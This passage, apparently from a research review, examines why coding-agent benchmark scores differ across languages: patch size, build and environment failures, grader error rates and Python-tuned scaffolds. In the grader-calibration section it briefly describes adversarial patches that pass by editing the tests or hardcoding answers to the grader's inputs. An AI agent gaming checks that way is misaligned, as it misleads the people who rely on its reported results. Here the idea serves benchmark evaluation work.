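Either the patch features or the repository features alone predict success almost as well as all 54 features together, and the issue text adds almost nothing. The three most influential features are the number of lines the patch deletes, the number of hunks and the average distance between hunks, followed by the number of top-level directories in the repository. Higher values of all four push the prediction toward failure, so the hardest tasks tend to need scattered edits in large repositories. Logistic regression, which gives each feature a fixed weight, reached an AUC of only 0.750, so the relationship is not simple.

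The issue text matters more for tasks of medium difficulty. At least one text feature was among the five strongest influences for 70% of tasks with a near-average predicted chance of success, compared with 27% of the easiest tasks and 7% of the hardest.

Clarity may still matter despite the weak overall result for issue text. The text features mostly describe length, grammar and wording, such as the number of pronouns per sentence, and a grammatically simple issue can still leave out what the agent needs. *Unlocking Model Potentials Through Adaptive Multi-Agent Scaffolding for Efficient Issue Resolution* (Chen, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) measures content more directly, by checking whether an issue names the faulty file and function, describes the fix, and gives enough information to reproduce the bug. It reports that 35.2% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified and 41.2% of those in SWE-bench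 Pro, a harder benchmark, don't name the faulty files or functions. Counting such issues in each language would measure clarity better than issue length does.

The AUC of 0.863 may overstate how well the model would predict results on new projects. Al-Haque and Johnson split the data by task, not by repository. With about 29 tasks per repository, most repositories in the test data probably also appear in the training data. A repository's file counts and directory structure nearly identify it, so the model could learn that the agent usually succeeds on a project without learning why. About four-fifths of the tasks come from SWE-smith, a collection of mostly artificial bugs, and the rest come from real code changes. The model could also improve its predictions by telling the two collections apart.

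The main limitation for comparing languages is that nearly all the projects are in Python and one model in one scaffold made every attempt. Using the results to adjust a Java score would assume that the features mean the same thing in Java. Java projects conventionally keep their code several folders down, under a path such as src/main/java, so directory depth is a weaker indicator of how complicated a Java project is.

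The general pattern seems to hold across models. In *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*, Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026) tested three Claude and three Qwen models on 2,487 tasks. All six tended to succeed on fixes that were less spread out and touched less central code. The associations were modest, between 0.14 and 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. Failures were relatively more common among patches that mix added and deleted lines than among those that mostly add or mostly delete. These tasks were all in Python too, so the study can't show whether the pattern holds in Rust or Java.

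### When longer patches are not harder

Kabir saw no obvious link between patch length and resolved rate across the languages in SWE-bench Multilingual. Rust patches change more lines on average, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best in Rust. Individual projects can show a sharper contrast, though the samples are small. The agent solved four of seven tasks from the Rust web framework axum, where the median patch is 64 lines across four files, but none of the five from Babel, a JavaScript compiler, where the median patch is two lines.

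*Multi-SWE-bench* has similar exceptions. Outside Python, JavaScript has the shortest patches and the highest clarity scores, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst in JavaScript with the adapted SWE-agent. C++ has the longest patches, but the same agent did second best there, after Java. Something other than patch length and rated clarity must therefore explain much of the difference between these languages.

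Patch size has limited power to predict success, even within Python. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) compared 19 agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and reports a correlation of −0.38 between patch size and success. Squaring this suggests that patch size accounts for about 14% of the variation in success. Most patches in this benchmark are short, so the correlation could be stronger across tasks with more varied patch sizes.

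All 19 agents failed the same 12 tasks, whose gold patches change between two and eight lines in a single file. Mehtiyev and Assunção compared these tasks with 25 others that also had short patches but that every agent solved. Patches averaged 4.8 lines for the unsolved tasks and 3.8 for the solved ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Missing information doesn't seem to explain the failures either, since eight of the 12 unsolved issues included code for reproducing the bug, compared with only six of the 25 solved ones.

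A patch's length doesn't show how hard it is to find the right place for it. The best-performing agents found the right file in all 12 unsolved tasks, but in ten of them they misjudged where in the program's design the fix belonged or how far it should reach. One task concerns Matplotlib, a Python plotting library. On some high-resolution screens, it doubles a figure's resolution for display and then saves the doubled value, so the resolution doubles again each time the figure is saved and reloaded. The three-line gold patch restores the original value before saving. The agent instead edited four files in the display code to try to stop the doubling itself.

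*DDBench* (2026), a benchmark of bugs in distributed systems, reports a correlation of −0.63 between patch size and success across 31 tasks, which is stronger than in SWE-bench Verified. But even among tasks with six-line fixes, the share of models that succeeded ranged from 10% to 90%, so patch size alone does not determine difficulty.

### Why a line of Java is not a line of Python

The same change takes more lines in some languages than in others. A programmer can add an optional setting to a Python function by giving the new parameter a default value, often by editing a single line. Java has no default parameter values, so the usual solution is a second version of the method, which takes several lines. Go programs often need three lines after a function call to check for an error and pass it on. In C++, changing a function's parameters often means editing both a header file and a source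 file, so the number of files changed isn't comparable across languages either.

Differences in wordiness between languages can't fully explain the gaps in patch length in *Multi-SWE-bench*, however. Java patches are on average about six times as long as Python patches, and few programmers would expect the same fix to need that many more lines in Java. JavaScript is roughly as concise as Python, but its patches are still almost five times as long. The tasks outside Python therefore probably involve larger changes, but the line counts don't show how much larger.

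One alternative is to rank patches by length within each language and compare, say, the shortest quarter of the Java patches with the shortest quarter of the Python patches. Unlike using raw line counts, this avoids treating a language's wordiness as difficulty. But if the Java tasks really are larger, ranking removes that difference too, and some of the difference in the task mix would look like a language effect.

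### Why the gold patch is an imperfect measure

The gold patch is one of many possible solutions. For the 1,083 tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 resolved in the study by Shayanfar and colleagues, its patches were typically larger than the gold patch in the FeatBench benchmark and smaller in FeatureBench. In FeatureBench, 33.8% of the gold-patch lines are comments and documentation, which an agent can often leave out and still pass the tests. If developers in one language write more documentation, their tasks will look harder when judged by patch size, even if the code changes are equally difficult.

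Long patches can also be repetitive. In *Multi-SWE-bench*, the Rust tasks that annotators expected to take up to 15 minutes have an average patch of 319 lines, compared with 114 lines for those expected to take between 15 minutes and an hour. *Multi-SWE-bench* explains that some easy tasks repeat the same simple edit many times. Ranking tasks by patch length would place these easy tasks among the hardest in Rust.

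## Builds, dependencies and environment setup

An agent can write a correct fix and still fail, because the fix counts only if the project builds and its tests run. Compiled languages require more steps than Python between an edit and a test result, and each step can fail for reasons unrelated to the bug.

### From source code to a test result

The table shows a correct fix going through these steps. A toolchain is a compiler or interpreter and its accompanying tools. A dependency is a library the project needs. Linking joins compiled pieces and libraries into a program.

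| Step | Typical Python task | Compiled-language task | How a correct fix can fail here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolchain | Pick a Python version | Pick matching versions of the compiler and build tool | The compiler is too old for the project |
| Dependencies | Download packages, mostly ready to use | Download or compile libraries, some of them from the operating system | A library is missing, or the download needs a password |
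| Compilation | Automatic and almost instant | Translate all the code that the tests need | The compiler runs out of time or memory, or rejects an unrelated file |
| Linking | None | Automatic in Go and Rust, often set up by hand in C and C++ | The command lists libraries in the wrong order |
| Test runner | Usually pytest | Varies by project, especially in C++ | The runner doesn't start, or the grader can't read its output |

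A compile error can block many tests at once, because the compiler usually has to accept a whole component before any of its tests can run. Python loads files as it needs them, so a mistake in one file may leave most tests working.

Linking can fail over details that have little to do with the code. *BuildBench* (2025) tested agents on compiling open-source software and found that they occasionally wrote a plausible command with its options in the wrong order, which is enough to break a build in common toolchains. Some agents also gave up after a few attempts on projects that needed several rounds of repair.

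### Three kinds of environment failure

Sometimes the benchmark's own environment is broken, so no agent can succeed. Benchmark builders usually store each environment as a Docker image, a saved copy of an operating system with the project and its dependencies installed. This prevents most breakage, but *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) warns that outside package servers and other online resources can still change or disappear. Such a failure is a defect in the benchmark and shouldn't count against the agent or the language.

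In other cases the environment works, but the agent can't build or run the project in it. Li and colleagues examined failed runs on SWE-bench-Live/MultiLang and concluded that agents failed to reproduce bugs or check fixes mostly because they didn't know how to run the project. This also happens in languages without a compiler. In some JavaScript projects in *Multi-SWE-bench*, agents started a development server, which keeps running until someone stops it, and the session ended early or the container crashed.

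Finally, a slow or troublesome build can use up the agent's budget. Limits on time, steps and money affect languages differently. Waiting twenty minutes for a C++ build takes a lot of time but only one step. Fixing ten small build errors one at a time takes at least ten steps, and having the model read long error logs costs money. A benchmark that limits only steps will therefore hide much of the effect of slow compilation, while one with a strict time limit will exaggerate it.

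Step limits may matter less now than they did in *Multi-SWE-bench*, where agents often ran out of rounds. Li and colleagues allowed newer models 100 steps, and only 5.41% of failures came from reaching the limit.

Several recent studies estimate how many agent failures come from builds, but they don't break the figures down by language. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) attributes 69 of 263 final failures (26.2%) to build, type or runtime errors. Of those 69 runs, 65 met none of the final groups of requirements, while most runs that failed because of wrong behavior earned partial credit. The category includes errors in code the agent wrote, so 26.2% is better read as an upper limit on the share caused by the environment.

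*Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026) reports that build and startup failures accounted for 14.4% of the runs that scored zero, and timeouts for 1.1%. For PetClinic, a Java application, startup failures alone made up 26.4%, probably because the Java runtime often took longer to start than the test system waited. The language plausibly contributed to these failures, but they also depended on how long the test system was set to wait.

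The share of failures caused by setup also depends on the model. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of server-side programming, the small model Qwen3-8B had 76 failures from missing file paths, compared with 19 for OpenAI's GPT-5. As models improve, a larger share of their remaining failures comes from faulty logic, so estimates from older models probably overstate how much setup matters today.

### Compiled files in the submitted diff

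Compiled files from an agent's run can make a correct fix impossible to grade. After the run, the scaffold typically uses Git to create a diff between the agent's copy of the project and the original. The grader then applies this diff to a clean copy with `git apply`.

Compiling a project can leave object files and executables in its folder, and the agent's diff may include them. An ordinary Git diff records that a binary file has changed but omits its contents, so `git apply` can't recreate the file. By default, the command also rejects the whole diff if any part of it fails. A correct fix in C can therefore score zero because the agent compiled the code to test it, even though the same fix would have passed without that step.

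*Multi-SWE-bench* reports this problem in C and C++. It added a ".gitignore" file to two of its scaffolds, MSWE-agent and MopenHands, so that Git leaves out compiled files with extensions such as ".o" and ".bin", but it calls for a more robust solution. A list of extensions can miss Linux executables, which often have no extension, and a project may contain a legitimate ".bin" file that the fix needs to change. Python creates compiled files too, but most Python projects already tell Git to ignore them.

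If the grader applies a fix to a C++ project but doesn't recompile it, the tests run the old program and the fix appears to do nothing. Badertdinov and colleagues therefore have their setup agent add commands to rebuild the project before each test run.

### How RepoLaunch builds projects

RepoLaunch, the system behind SWE-bench-Live/MultiLang, uses language models to do the setup work in three stages:

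1. In the preparation stage, an agent scans the project's files and chooses a base image with a suitable toolchain.
2. In the build stage, a second agent installs dependencies and compiles the code. It has up to 60 steps on Linux, 30 minutes per command, web search and written advice on the language's common tools. Another agent then checks that most of the tests pass.
3. In the management stage, a further agent works out the shortest list of commands that rebuilds the project after an edit, and writes a program to read the test results.

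Li and colleagues report how many candidate tasks survived. The third column below combines the build and management stages, and the last gives the most common reason tasks failed in the build stage.

| Language | Built (%) | Built, with working rebuild and test commands (%) | Main cause of build failures (share of failures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C# | 92.0 | 87.6 | Timeout or out of memory (25.9%) |
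| JavaScript / TypeScript | 89.0 | 82.2 | Could not run the tests (33.2%) |
| C / C++ | 82.4 | 71.2 | Timeout or out of memory (61.2%) |
| Java | 78.0 | 73.2 | Compilation (21.7%) |
| Python (older version) | 76.2 | – | – |
| Go | 72.3 | 68.7 | Timeout or out of memory (36.7%) |
| Rust | 72.1 | 58.5 | Timeout or out of memory (22.0%) |

Python comes fifth of seven, although Li and colleagues describe Python setup on Linux as usually trivial. The Python figure comes from an older version of RepoLaunch, but Python didn't stand out either when the team ran a single version on 152 tasks from established benchmarks. RepoLaunch built 78.6% of the Python tasks, 81.3% of the C and C++ tasks and 70.0% of the Rust tasks. On the same tasks, SWE-agent did worst on Python, at 52.4%. The Python projects included scikit-learn and astropy, which contain compiled code, and the team deliberately chose versions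 far apart in time. *SetupX* (2026) describes automated Python setup as particularly challenging, because projects package their code in different ways and often depend on libraries written in other languages.

The success rates also don't reflect differences in effort. In the build stage, RepoLaunch used $1.82 of model time per C or C++ task, compared with $0.59 for Python and $0.45 for Java. Most C and C++ failures came from exceeding the half-hour time limit or the hardware's memory, and Li and colleagues say more generous limits would mostly fix them.

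Languages rank in a different order on a different set of projects. In *Multi-Docker-Eval*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on setting up environments for 334 tasks from 40 repositories in nine languages. Go had the highest success rate, 54.5%, and C/C++, Java and Rust were among the weaker languages. They credit Go's standardized dependency management. Project size may explain why Go ranks so differently in the two studies, because their repositories were all under 100 megabytes, whereas RepoLaunch's Go failures often involved timeouts or memory.

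Fu and colleagues also tested the version of RepoLaunch available in 2025, and it succeeded on an average of 8.9% of tasks. Their definition of success was stricter than the one in the RepoLaunch study. They required a test script that failed before the fix and passed after it, while in the RepoLaunch study a build was successful if most tests passed. Setup success rates from different studies therefore can't be compared without checking each study's definition of success.

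### SWE-rebench V2 and the value of retrying

SWE-rebench V2 applies a similar approach to 20 languages. Badertdinov and colleagues started with 21,692 repositories and gave an agent one attempt to set up each, using the most recent task they had collected from it. They reused the resulting setup for all other tasks from that repository. Setup succeeded for only about 20% of the repositories, and the final dataset has 32,079 tasks from 3,617 repositories.

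A smaller experiment suggests that many of the others could have been set up. The team took 103 tasks with known working setups, each from a different repository, and let the agent try each one ten times. A setup counted as correct only if it produced the same list of fail-to-pass tests as the manual one. The best configuration succeeded on 27.1% of tasks with one attempt and on 62.7% with ten. A fixed sequence of steps, which couldn't explore the project freely, improved only from 12.1% to 15.7%. Common mistakes included choosing the wrong toolchain version, missing a system library, working in the wrong folder of a large repository and stopping at a plausible but incomplete setup.

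Badertdinov and colleagues don't report setup success by language, and this experiment covered languages too unevenly to measure it, with 55 Python tasks and only two in C++. The finished dataset is weak evidence that Go was easier to set up than Python. Go supplied 20.6% of the final tasks and Python 21.6%, although Go had about a third fewer candidate tasks before setup. However, later checks on the tests and issue descriptions also removed tasks, so setup may not explain the difference.

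### The projects that survive

Kabir discarded roughly 30% of candidate repositories because they could not be built or were too slow, so scores on SWE-bench Multilingual probably understate how much trouble builds cause in ordinary work. The published data don't break down these losses by language, so readers can't tell which language's score benefited most.

The RepoLaunch figures give a rough idea of how much this could matter. RepoLaunch built usable environments for 87.6% of the C# candidates and 58.5% of the Rust candidates. On the finished benchmark, GPT-5.5 in SWE-agent resolved 44.9% of the C# tasks and 28.1% of the Rust tasks, a gap of 16.8 points. If it failed every task that RepoLaunch couldn't set up, its rates on the wider pool would be 39.3% and 16.4%, and the gap would grow to 22.9 points. If it resolved those tasks at the same rates as on the benchmark, the gap would stay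 the same. The true gap is probably in between, unless the projects that are hard to build have easier bugs.

RepoLaunch had its highest success rates with the smallest and the largest repositories, so large projects do not always drop out. Li and colleagues attribute the pattern to simple settings in small projects and good documentation in large ones. Software that needs several connected services is more likely to be missing. SWE-rebench V2 accepts only projects that run in a single container, which rules out many systems with separate databases or message queues. In the RepoLaunch study, the need for a database or Docker server caused 9.9% of the C# build failures and 8.6% of those in Go, but none in C and C++.

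Dataset builders may also apply different rules to different languages to limit the computing time spent on setup. Badertdinov and colleagues required at least 25 GitHub stars and 15 closed issues for projects in widely used languages, but only 10 stars and one closed issue for projects in rarer ones. The stricter rule kept 20% of the C++ repositories, while all 1,193 C repositories were kept. A comparison of C and C++ scores on this dataset would therefore also compare projects of different popularity.

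Agents do not necessarily do well in languages that are easy to set up, even when the environment is ready. Badertdinov and colleagues ran seven models on 60 tasks in each of five languages, all with working environments. Claude Opus 4.5 resolved 15.0% of the Go tasks and 28.9% of the Rust tasks, and no model did better on Go than on Rust. Go's simple build system can't explain its low score, so the cause must lie in the tasks, the tests or the models' knowledge of Go.

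### Measuring the effect of the environment

The most direct check is to run the tests with the gold patch, which should pass them all, and with an empty patch, which should fail the fail-to-pass tests and pass the rest. If the gold patch fails, the environment or the tests are faulty, and the task can't measure the agent.

Running the tests with an empty patch can reveal problems that running them with the gold patch misses. *MEnvAgent* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) built environments for 1,000 tasks in ten languages. On average, the tests passed with the gold patch in 49.0% of cases, but they also failed without it in only 38.4% of cases. So in roughly a fifth of the environments where the tests passed with the gold patch, they couldn't show whether the bug had been fixed.

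Benchmark builders usually run such checks when they create a task. Badertdinov and colleagues ran each task three times and removed about 3% of those remaining because the results changed between runs. But the agent may have less memory or time than the builders had, or no internet access. Researchers comparing languages should therefore repeat both checks in the agent's container and under the agent's limits. It also helps to apply the gold patch to the container as the agent left it, because a new failure there would suggest that the agent damaged a working setup.

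The next step is to classify the failed runs. The logs can show whether the agent completed a build, whether it ran the relevant tests and what it was doing when it reached a limit. Language models can do much of this sorting, but people should check a sample. In the RepoLaunch study, the shares a model assigned to each category differed from human labels by up to 20%, so small differences between languages may be due to classification error.

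The researcher can then report the scores with environment failures counted and excluded. In this invented example, an agent attempts 50 tasks in each language:

| Outcome | Python | Rust |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 30 | 20 |
| Wrong fix | 18 | 15 |
| Broken benchmark environment | 1 | 4 |
| Agent could not build the project | 1 | 6 |
| Builds used up the budget | 0 | 5 |
| Score, all tasks counted | 60.0% | 40.0% |
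| Score, broken environments excluded | 61.2% | 43.5% |
| Score, all environment failures excluded | 62.5% | 57.1% |

Python leads Rust by 20 points in the raw scores, by about 18 after excluding broken environments, and by about 5 after excluding all environment failures. The 18-point gap is more useful to a company choosing an agent. The 5-point gap better reflects the difference in how well the agent repairs code once it can run it, although the Rust tasks it managed to build may be the easier ones.

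When a run reaches a limit, repeating it with a larger budget is more informative than excluding it. If doubling the time limit raises the Rust score by six points and the Python score by one, five points of the original gap came from the time limit.

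## Tests and graders of uneven quality

Even when the environment works, a grader can reject a correct patch because the tests require a detail that isn't in the issue, or accept a wrong one because the tests check too little. If these errors are more common in one language than in another, an agent can score differently in the two languages while solving the same share of problems.

Both errors occur in real benchmarks. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) describes a task in SWE-bench Verified about a Django date field that crashes when someone enters a very large year. The hidden test requires the repaired code to return exactly "0-0-0", which the issue doesn't mention, so a fix that stops the crash and returns the submitted values fails. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite error in flipt, a Go project. The tests for a new cache covered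 only its error handling, so a cache that never stored anything would pass.

### How grading errors change a score

Let *r* be the true solve rate, meaning the share of tasks for which the agent writes a correct patch. Let *a* be the share of correct patches that the grader rejects, and *b* the share of wrong patches that it accepts. Then

observed rate = *r*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *r*)*b*.

In this invented example, an agent solves 60% of the problems in each of two languages:

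| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| True solve rate (*r*) | 60% | 60% |
| Correct patches rejected (*a*) | 5% | 20% |
| Wrong patches accepted (*b*) | 10% | 2% |
| Correct and accepted, share of all tasks | 57.0% | 48.0% |
| Wrong but accepted, share of all tasks | 4.0% | 0.8% |
| Observed rate | 61.0% | 48.8% |

The scores differ by 12.2 points although the agent is equally competent in both languages. Language A's score is close to its true value only because its two errors almost cancel out.

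As agents improve, *a* matters more and *b* matters less, because there are fewer wrong patches left to accept. An agent that solved every problem would score 1 − *a*. Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified and 86.6% on SWE-bench Multilingual. If it had solved every task, graders that rejected 5% of correct patches in Python and 13.4% in the other languages would have produced those scores. There's no evidence that it solved every task, but grading errors of this size could account for the whole gap.

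### How often Python graders are wrong

Python's graders have serious flaws of their own. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. They found material problems in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of these tasks:

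- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow, enforcing details of one particular solution.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide, checking for behavior that the description didn't ask for. In a task from SymPy, a Python mathematics library, the developers' change fixed three issues. The agent saw only one of them, but the tests covered all three.
- The other 5.1% had various other problems.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 often failed, where one would expect more flaws. It amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the full benchmark, and there may be more flawed tasks among the other 362.

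Aggarwal and Hu had two language models read the issue and tests for each of the 500 tasks and judge whether a reasonable, correct fix could fail. Both models flagged 117 tasks (23%). On a separate set of tasks with known answers, the pair caught 89% of the flawed tasks and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. The researchers then had a model loosen the flagged requirements and regraded 2,186 patches that had failed the original tests, of which 61% passed. Some of the patches that passed are probably wrong, because loosening sound tests also allows more patches to pass. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed.

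Python tests also accept many wrong patches. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests for half of SWE-bench Verified and found that about 20% of the accepted patches from the top 30 agents were wrong. The top-ranked agent fell to fifth place when its score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%.

Together, the two studies allow a rough estimate of both error rates. The resolved rates that Aggarwal and Hu report imply that an average top-30 submission passed about 373 of the 500 tasks. If 74 of those patches (20%) were wrong and 45 rejected patches were correct (the median number of tasks that submissions gained from the loosened tests), then *a* is about 13%, *b* is about 47%, and the true solve rate is 69% rather than the measured 75%. The two studies may not have used the same 30 submissions, and either set of revised tests could also misjudge patches. Still, the error rates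 in the invented example look low by comparison.

These rates depend on the agent as well as the tests, because an agent can pass an unfair test by remembering the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible, OpenAI reports. In one of them, the tests require a new Django parameter, `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't clearly ask for. The model's reasoning showed that it knew about the parameter from Django's later history. Agents will remember fewer fixes from projects in other languages that appear less often in training data, so equally narrow tests could reject more correct patches there.

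### Ratings of test quality by language

Annotators for *Multi-SWE-bench* rated how well each candidate task's tests covered the change, on a scale from 0 to 3. The benchmark excludes tasks that scored 0 or 1. The percentages below leave out candidates the annotators flagged for a serious problem.

| Language | Candidates rated | Top score (%) | Score of 0 or 1, removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 146 | 78 | 10 |
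| Rust | 328 | 55 | 22 |
| C++ | 162 | 55 | 17 |
| Go | 579 | 49 | 25 |
| TypeScript | 382 | 37 | 28 |
| C | 200 | 25 | 34 |
| JavaScript | 586 | 9 | 39 |

The filter left large differences between languages. At least 111 of the 128 Java tasks in the finished benchmark have the top score, compared with at most 54 of the 356 JavaScript tasks.

Java has the best ratings and the highest resolved rates outside Python, while JavaScript has the worst ratings and some of the lowest rates. Tests that miss errors should raise a language's score, so they probably don't explain this pattern. They can't have raised JavaScript's score by much. If a grader accepts correct patches more often than wrong ones, the observed rate can't be lower than *b*, the share of wrong patches it accepts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's JavaScript rate in the adapted SWE-agent was 4.8%, so the tests accepted at most about 5% of that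 agent's wrong patches.

Poorly rated tests could explain a low score if they also reject correct patches, but the ratings don't show whether they do. The annotation followed the guidelines for SWE-bench Verified, which asked in part whether the tests might reject valid solutions, so a low coverage score may mean that the tests reject correct patches or that they accept incorrect ones. As with issue clarity, some of the difference in ratings may also come from some raters being stricter than others.

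Individual cases confirm that both errors happen outside Python. In *Longtail-SWE*, a benchmark of less common languages, one task requires a setting to accept Elixir text as well as the older Erlang format. According to *Longtail-SWE* (2026), three patches by Claude Opus 5.5 did this but failed until the benchmark's developers repaired the tests. In another task, the tests checked only some of the error types involved and accepted an incomplete patch. The developers chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't provide error rates.

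*SWEPatchTest* (2026) has 82,579 patches for 619 tasks in ten languages, but it counts a patch as correct if it passes the benchmark's official tests. It therefore can't be used to measure how often those tests are wrong, which would require someone to judge the patches independently.

### When a hidden test stops the build

In compiled languages, a hidden test that calls a function the issue didn't name can make a whole group of tests fail. Suppose an issue asks for a Rust parser to accept trailing commas. The developers add a function, `parse_with_options`, and their new test calls it. An agent solves the problem by fixing the existing `parse` function instead. When the grader adds the hidden test, the compiler can't find `parse_with_options`, so the test program doesn't build and every test in it fails. The failure often extends beyond one file, because Go compiles the tests in a package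 together and Java build tools usually compile all the test files in a module together.

Something similar can happen in Python. OpenAI cites a task from pylint, a Python code checker, whose test file begins by importing a function called `get_annotation`. The issue doesn't mention that name, and Python can't load the file if no function has it. But if a Python test calls a missing function only in its own body, the other tests in the file still run.

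A task is unresolved whether one test fails or a hundred do, so losing the whole test file changes the resolved rate only if the patch would have passed the graded tests. This can happen when reviewers drop an irrelevant test from the graded list but leave it in the file, where it still has to compile. A Rust test may also fail to compile if the agent's function returns a 64-bit integer where the test expects a 32-bit one, even if the value is right, whereas Python has only one integer type. In the logs, these failures can look like the agent's own build errors, which would inflate the count of environment failures described in the previous section.

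Data from *Multi-SWE-bench* suggest that hidden tests in Rust and C++ often depend on code that the gold patch adds. The benchmark counts tests that produce no result when the hidden tests are added to the old code, but pass after the gold patch. These average 287 per task in tokio, a Rust library, and 43 in the C++ library nlohmann/json. In both projects, the average number of tests that run on the old code and fail rounds to zero. Svelte, which supplies most of the JavaScript tasks, averages 5.5 such failures per task and has no missing results. Compile errors are the most likely explanation for the missing results, but they don't show that the tests are unfair, because the issue may have named the new functions.

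Rust programmers often put tests in the same file as the code they check. Badertdinov and colleagues separate tests from the fix by file name, which would leave such tests in the gold patch, so they flag the affected tasks. A grader that expected those tests to pass would reject every agent's patch because the tests would be missing.

### Stating the interface in the task

The usual remedy is to tell the agent which names the tests will use. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) covers Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript, and gives each task a rewritten problem statement and a list of requirements based on the tests. Where necessary, it also adds an "interface" section with the expected class and function names, because otherwise correct solutions were failing the tests over names. Badertdinov and colleagues generate similar information automatically, including each function's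 signature, which lists its inputs and outputs.

Agents tend to score much lower on flawed tasks. Badertdinov and colleagues compared tasks that looked sound with tasks flagged for problems such as unstated names, tests tied to unrelated code or missing outside information. The two groups had similar mixes of languages and patch sizes. On a single attempt, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 22% of the sound tasks and 6% of the flagged ones. The flagged tasks may also have been harder in other ways, so the flaws may not explain the whole difference.

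Instructions that state the interface can still omit requirements that the tests enforce. Dan and colleagues found that this was the main defect in 141 SWE-bench Pro tasks. In another 22, the instructions were too detailed and gave away parts of the tests or the solution. A comparison between languages needs to treat every language the same way, because a benchmark that states interfaces for its Java tasks but not its Python tasks would make Java look easier.

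### Audits of SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in February 2026 and withdrew the recommendation in July. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a review by AI agents and researchers found 27.4% of the 731 public tasks broken, while engineers reviewing the same flagged tasks put the figure at 34.1%. Aggarwal and Hu flagged 35% of Pro tasks for tests that could reject correct fixes, compared with 23% of SWE-bench Verified tasks. This difference doesn't show that graders are worse outside Python, because Pro includes Python too, its tasks are larger, and Aggarwal and Hu had no Pro tasks known to be sound on which to measure false flags.

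None of these headline figures is broken down by language. The closest evidence comes from Dan and colleagues, who found separate faults in the software that runs the tests for each language:

| Language | Fault in the grading software | Tasks changed |
|---|---|---|
| Go | It ran the whole repository's tests, causing timeouts and memory failures | 253 |
| Python | It could start up to 128 parallel processes and crash before running any test | 239 |
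| JavaScript / TypeScript | It listed some tests under the wrong file and dropped some failures | 47 |

The faults in Go and Python would mainly make correct patches fail, while dropped failures could let wrong ones pass. The last column counts repaired tasks, not wrongly graded ones, so it can't supply values for *a* and *b*.

Dan and colleagues repaired 391 tasks and removed 89. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code resolved 99.4% of the remaining 642, failing only four. In 2025, Deng and colleagues had found that models generally did better in Python and Go than in several of the JavaScript and TypeScript projects. With only four failures, Claude Opus 5 can show little such gap on these 642 tasks. The repairs can't explain all of this change, because models also improved greatly between the two studies, but some of the repairs' effect is visible directly. Of 27 tasks with repaired instructions,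 18 were unsolved by every agent setup tested before the repair, and all the frontier systems now solve 15.

### Calibrating a grader

Benchmark builders can test a grader by giving it patches whose quality they already know. Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) did this in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* for 100 tasks in 11 languages, written by engineers who know the projects. The graders give partial credit, on a scale from 0 to 1.

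| Patch given to the grader | Required result | Tasks with this check |
|---|---|---|
| The author's reference solution | Exactly 1 | 100 |
| No change, or only a new comment | Exactly 0 | 100 |
| A different but valid solution | Pass | 35 |
| An adversarial patch | Fail | 30 |
| A lazy or empty patch | Low score | 42 |

Adversarial patches are designed to pass without solving the problem, for example by editing the tests or hardcoding answers to the grader's inputs. The reference and empty patches catch broken graders, but a grader can accept the reference patch, reject the empty one, and still reject 20% of correct patches. The alternative solutions test whether a grader rejects correct patches, and the adversarial and lazy patches test whether it accepts incorrect ones. Fewer than half of the tasks have these extra checks, and patches written by a task's author may not resemble the mistakes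 agents make.

To correct a score for grading errors, researchers would need independent judgments of a sample of real agent patches in each language. They could then estimate *a* and *b* and solve the formula for the true rate:

*r* = (observed rate − *b*) / (1 − *a* − *b*)

The precision of the correction depends on the sample size. Suppose experts identify 100 correct patches in language B and find that the grader rejected 20. The 95% confidence interval for *a* runs from about 12% to 28%. Even if *b* is known to be exactly 2%, the observed rate of 48.8% could correspond to a true rate anywhere from 54% to 67%, a range as wide as the false gap in the original example. Halving the uncertainty in *a* would require about 400 correct patches in that language.

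## Agent software built for Python

A scaffold can raise an agent's score in one language and lower it in another while the model, the tasks and the tests stay the same. Developers tuned most early scaffolds on Python benchmarks, and some of the scaffolds' code works only on Python. Kabir describes this as overfitting to SWE-bench Verified, meaning the tuning helps on that benchmark but not elsewhere.

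### Where a scaffold depends on Python

Agent software depends on Python most directly in fault localization, the search for the code that needs to change. Many repositories are too large for a model to read in full, so some scaffolds first parse each file into a syntax tree, a structured outline of its classes, functions and statements. They use the tree to produce a short "skeleton" that lists the file's functions without their contents. Python comes with a parser for its own code, but that parser can't read Java or Rust. Kabir quotes the SWE-bench Multimodal paper, which found that Agentless and two similar systems, Moatless and AutoCodeRover, all start by parsing syntax trees. SWE-agent doesn't, so parsing them can't explain the 20-point gap that Kabir measured with it.

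Prompts can favor Python too. An instruction to write and run a short script that reproduces the bug suits Python, where one new file and one command are often enough. In Java or Rust, an equivalent script usually has to compile against the project first. Test commands can also be specific to Python, and a scaffold that runs pytest gets no test results from a project that uses Maven or Cargo. Li and colleagues left Agentless out of their tests because it supports only Python, and they note that repo2run, an earlier tool for setting up repositories, hard-codes `pip install` and `pytest`.

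Written advice about a language can measurably improve an agent's results. With its usual guides to each language's build and test tools, RepoLaunch found working rebuild and test commands for 89.2% of the projects it had built, compared with 80.2% without them. Li and colleagues say that the guides are becoming less useful as models learn more about each language.

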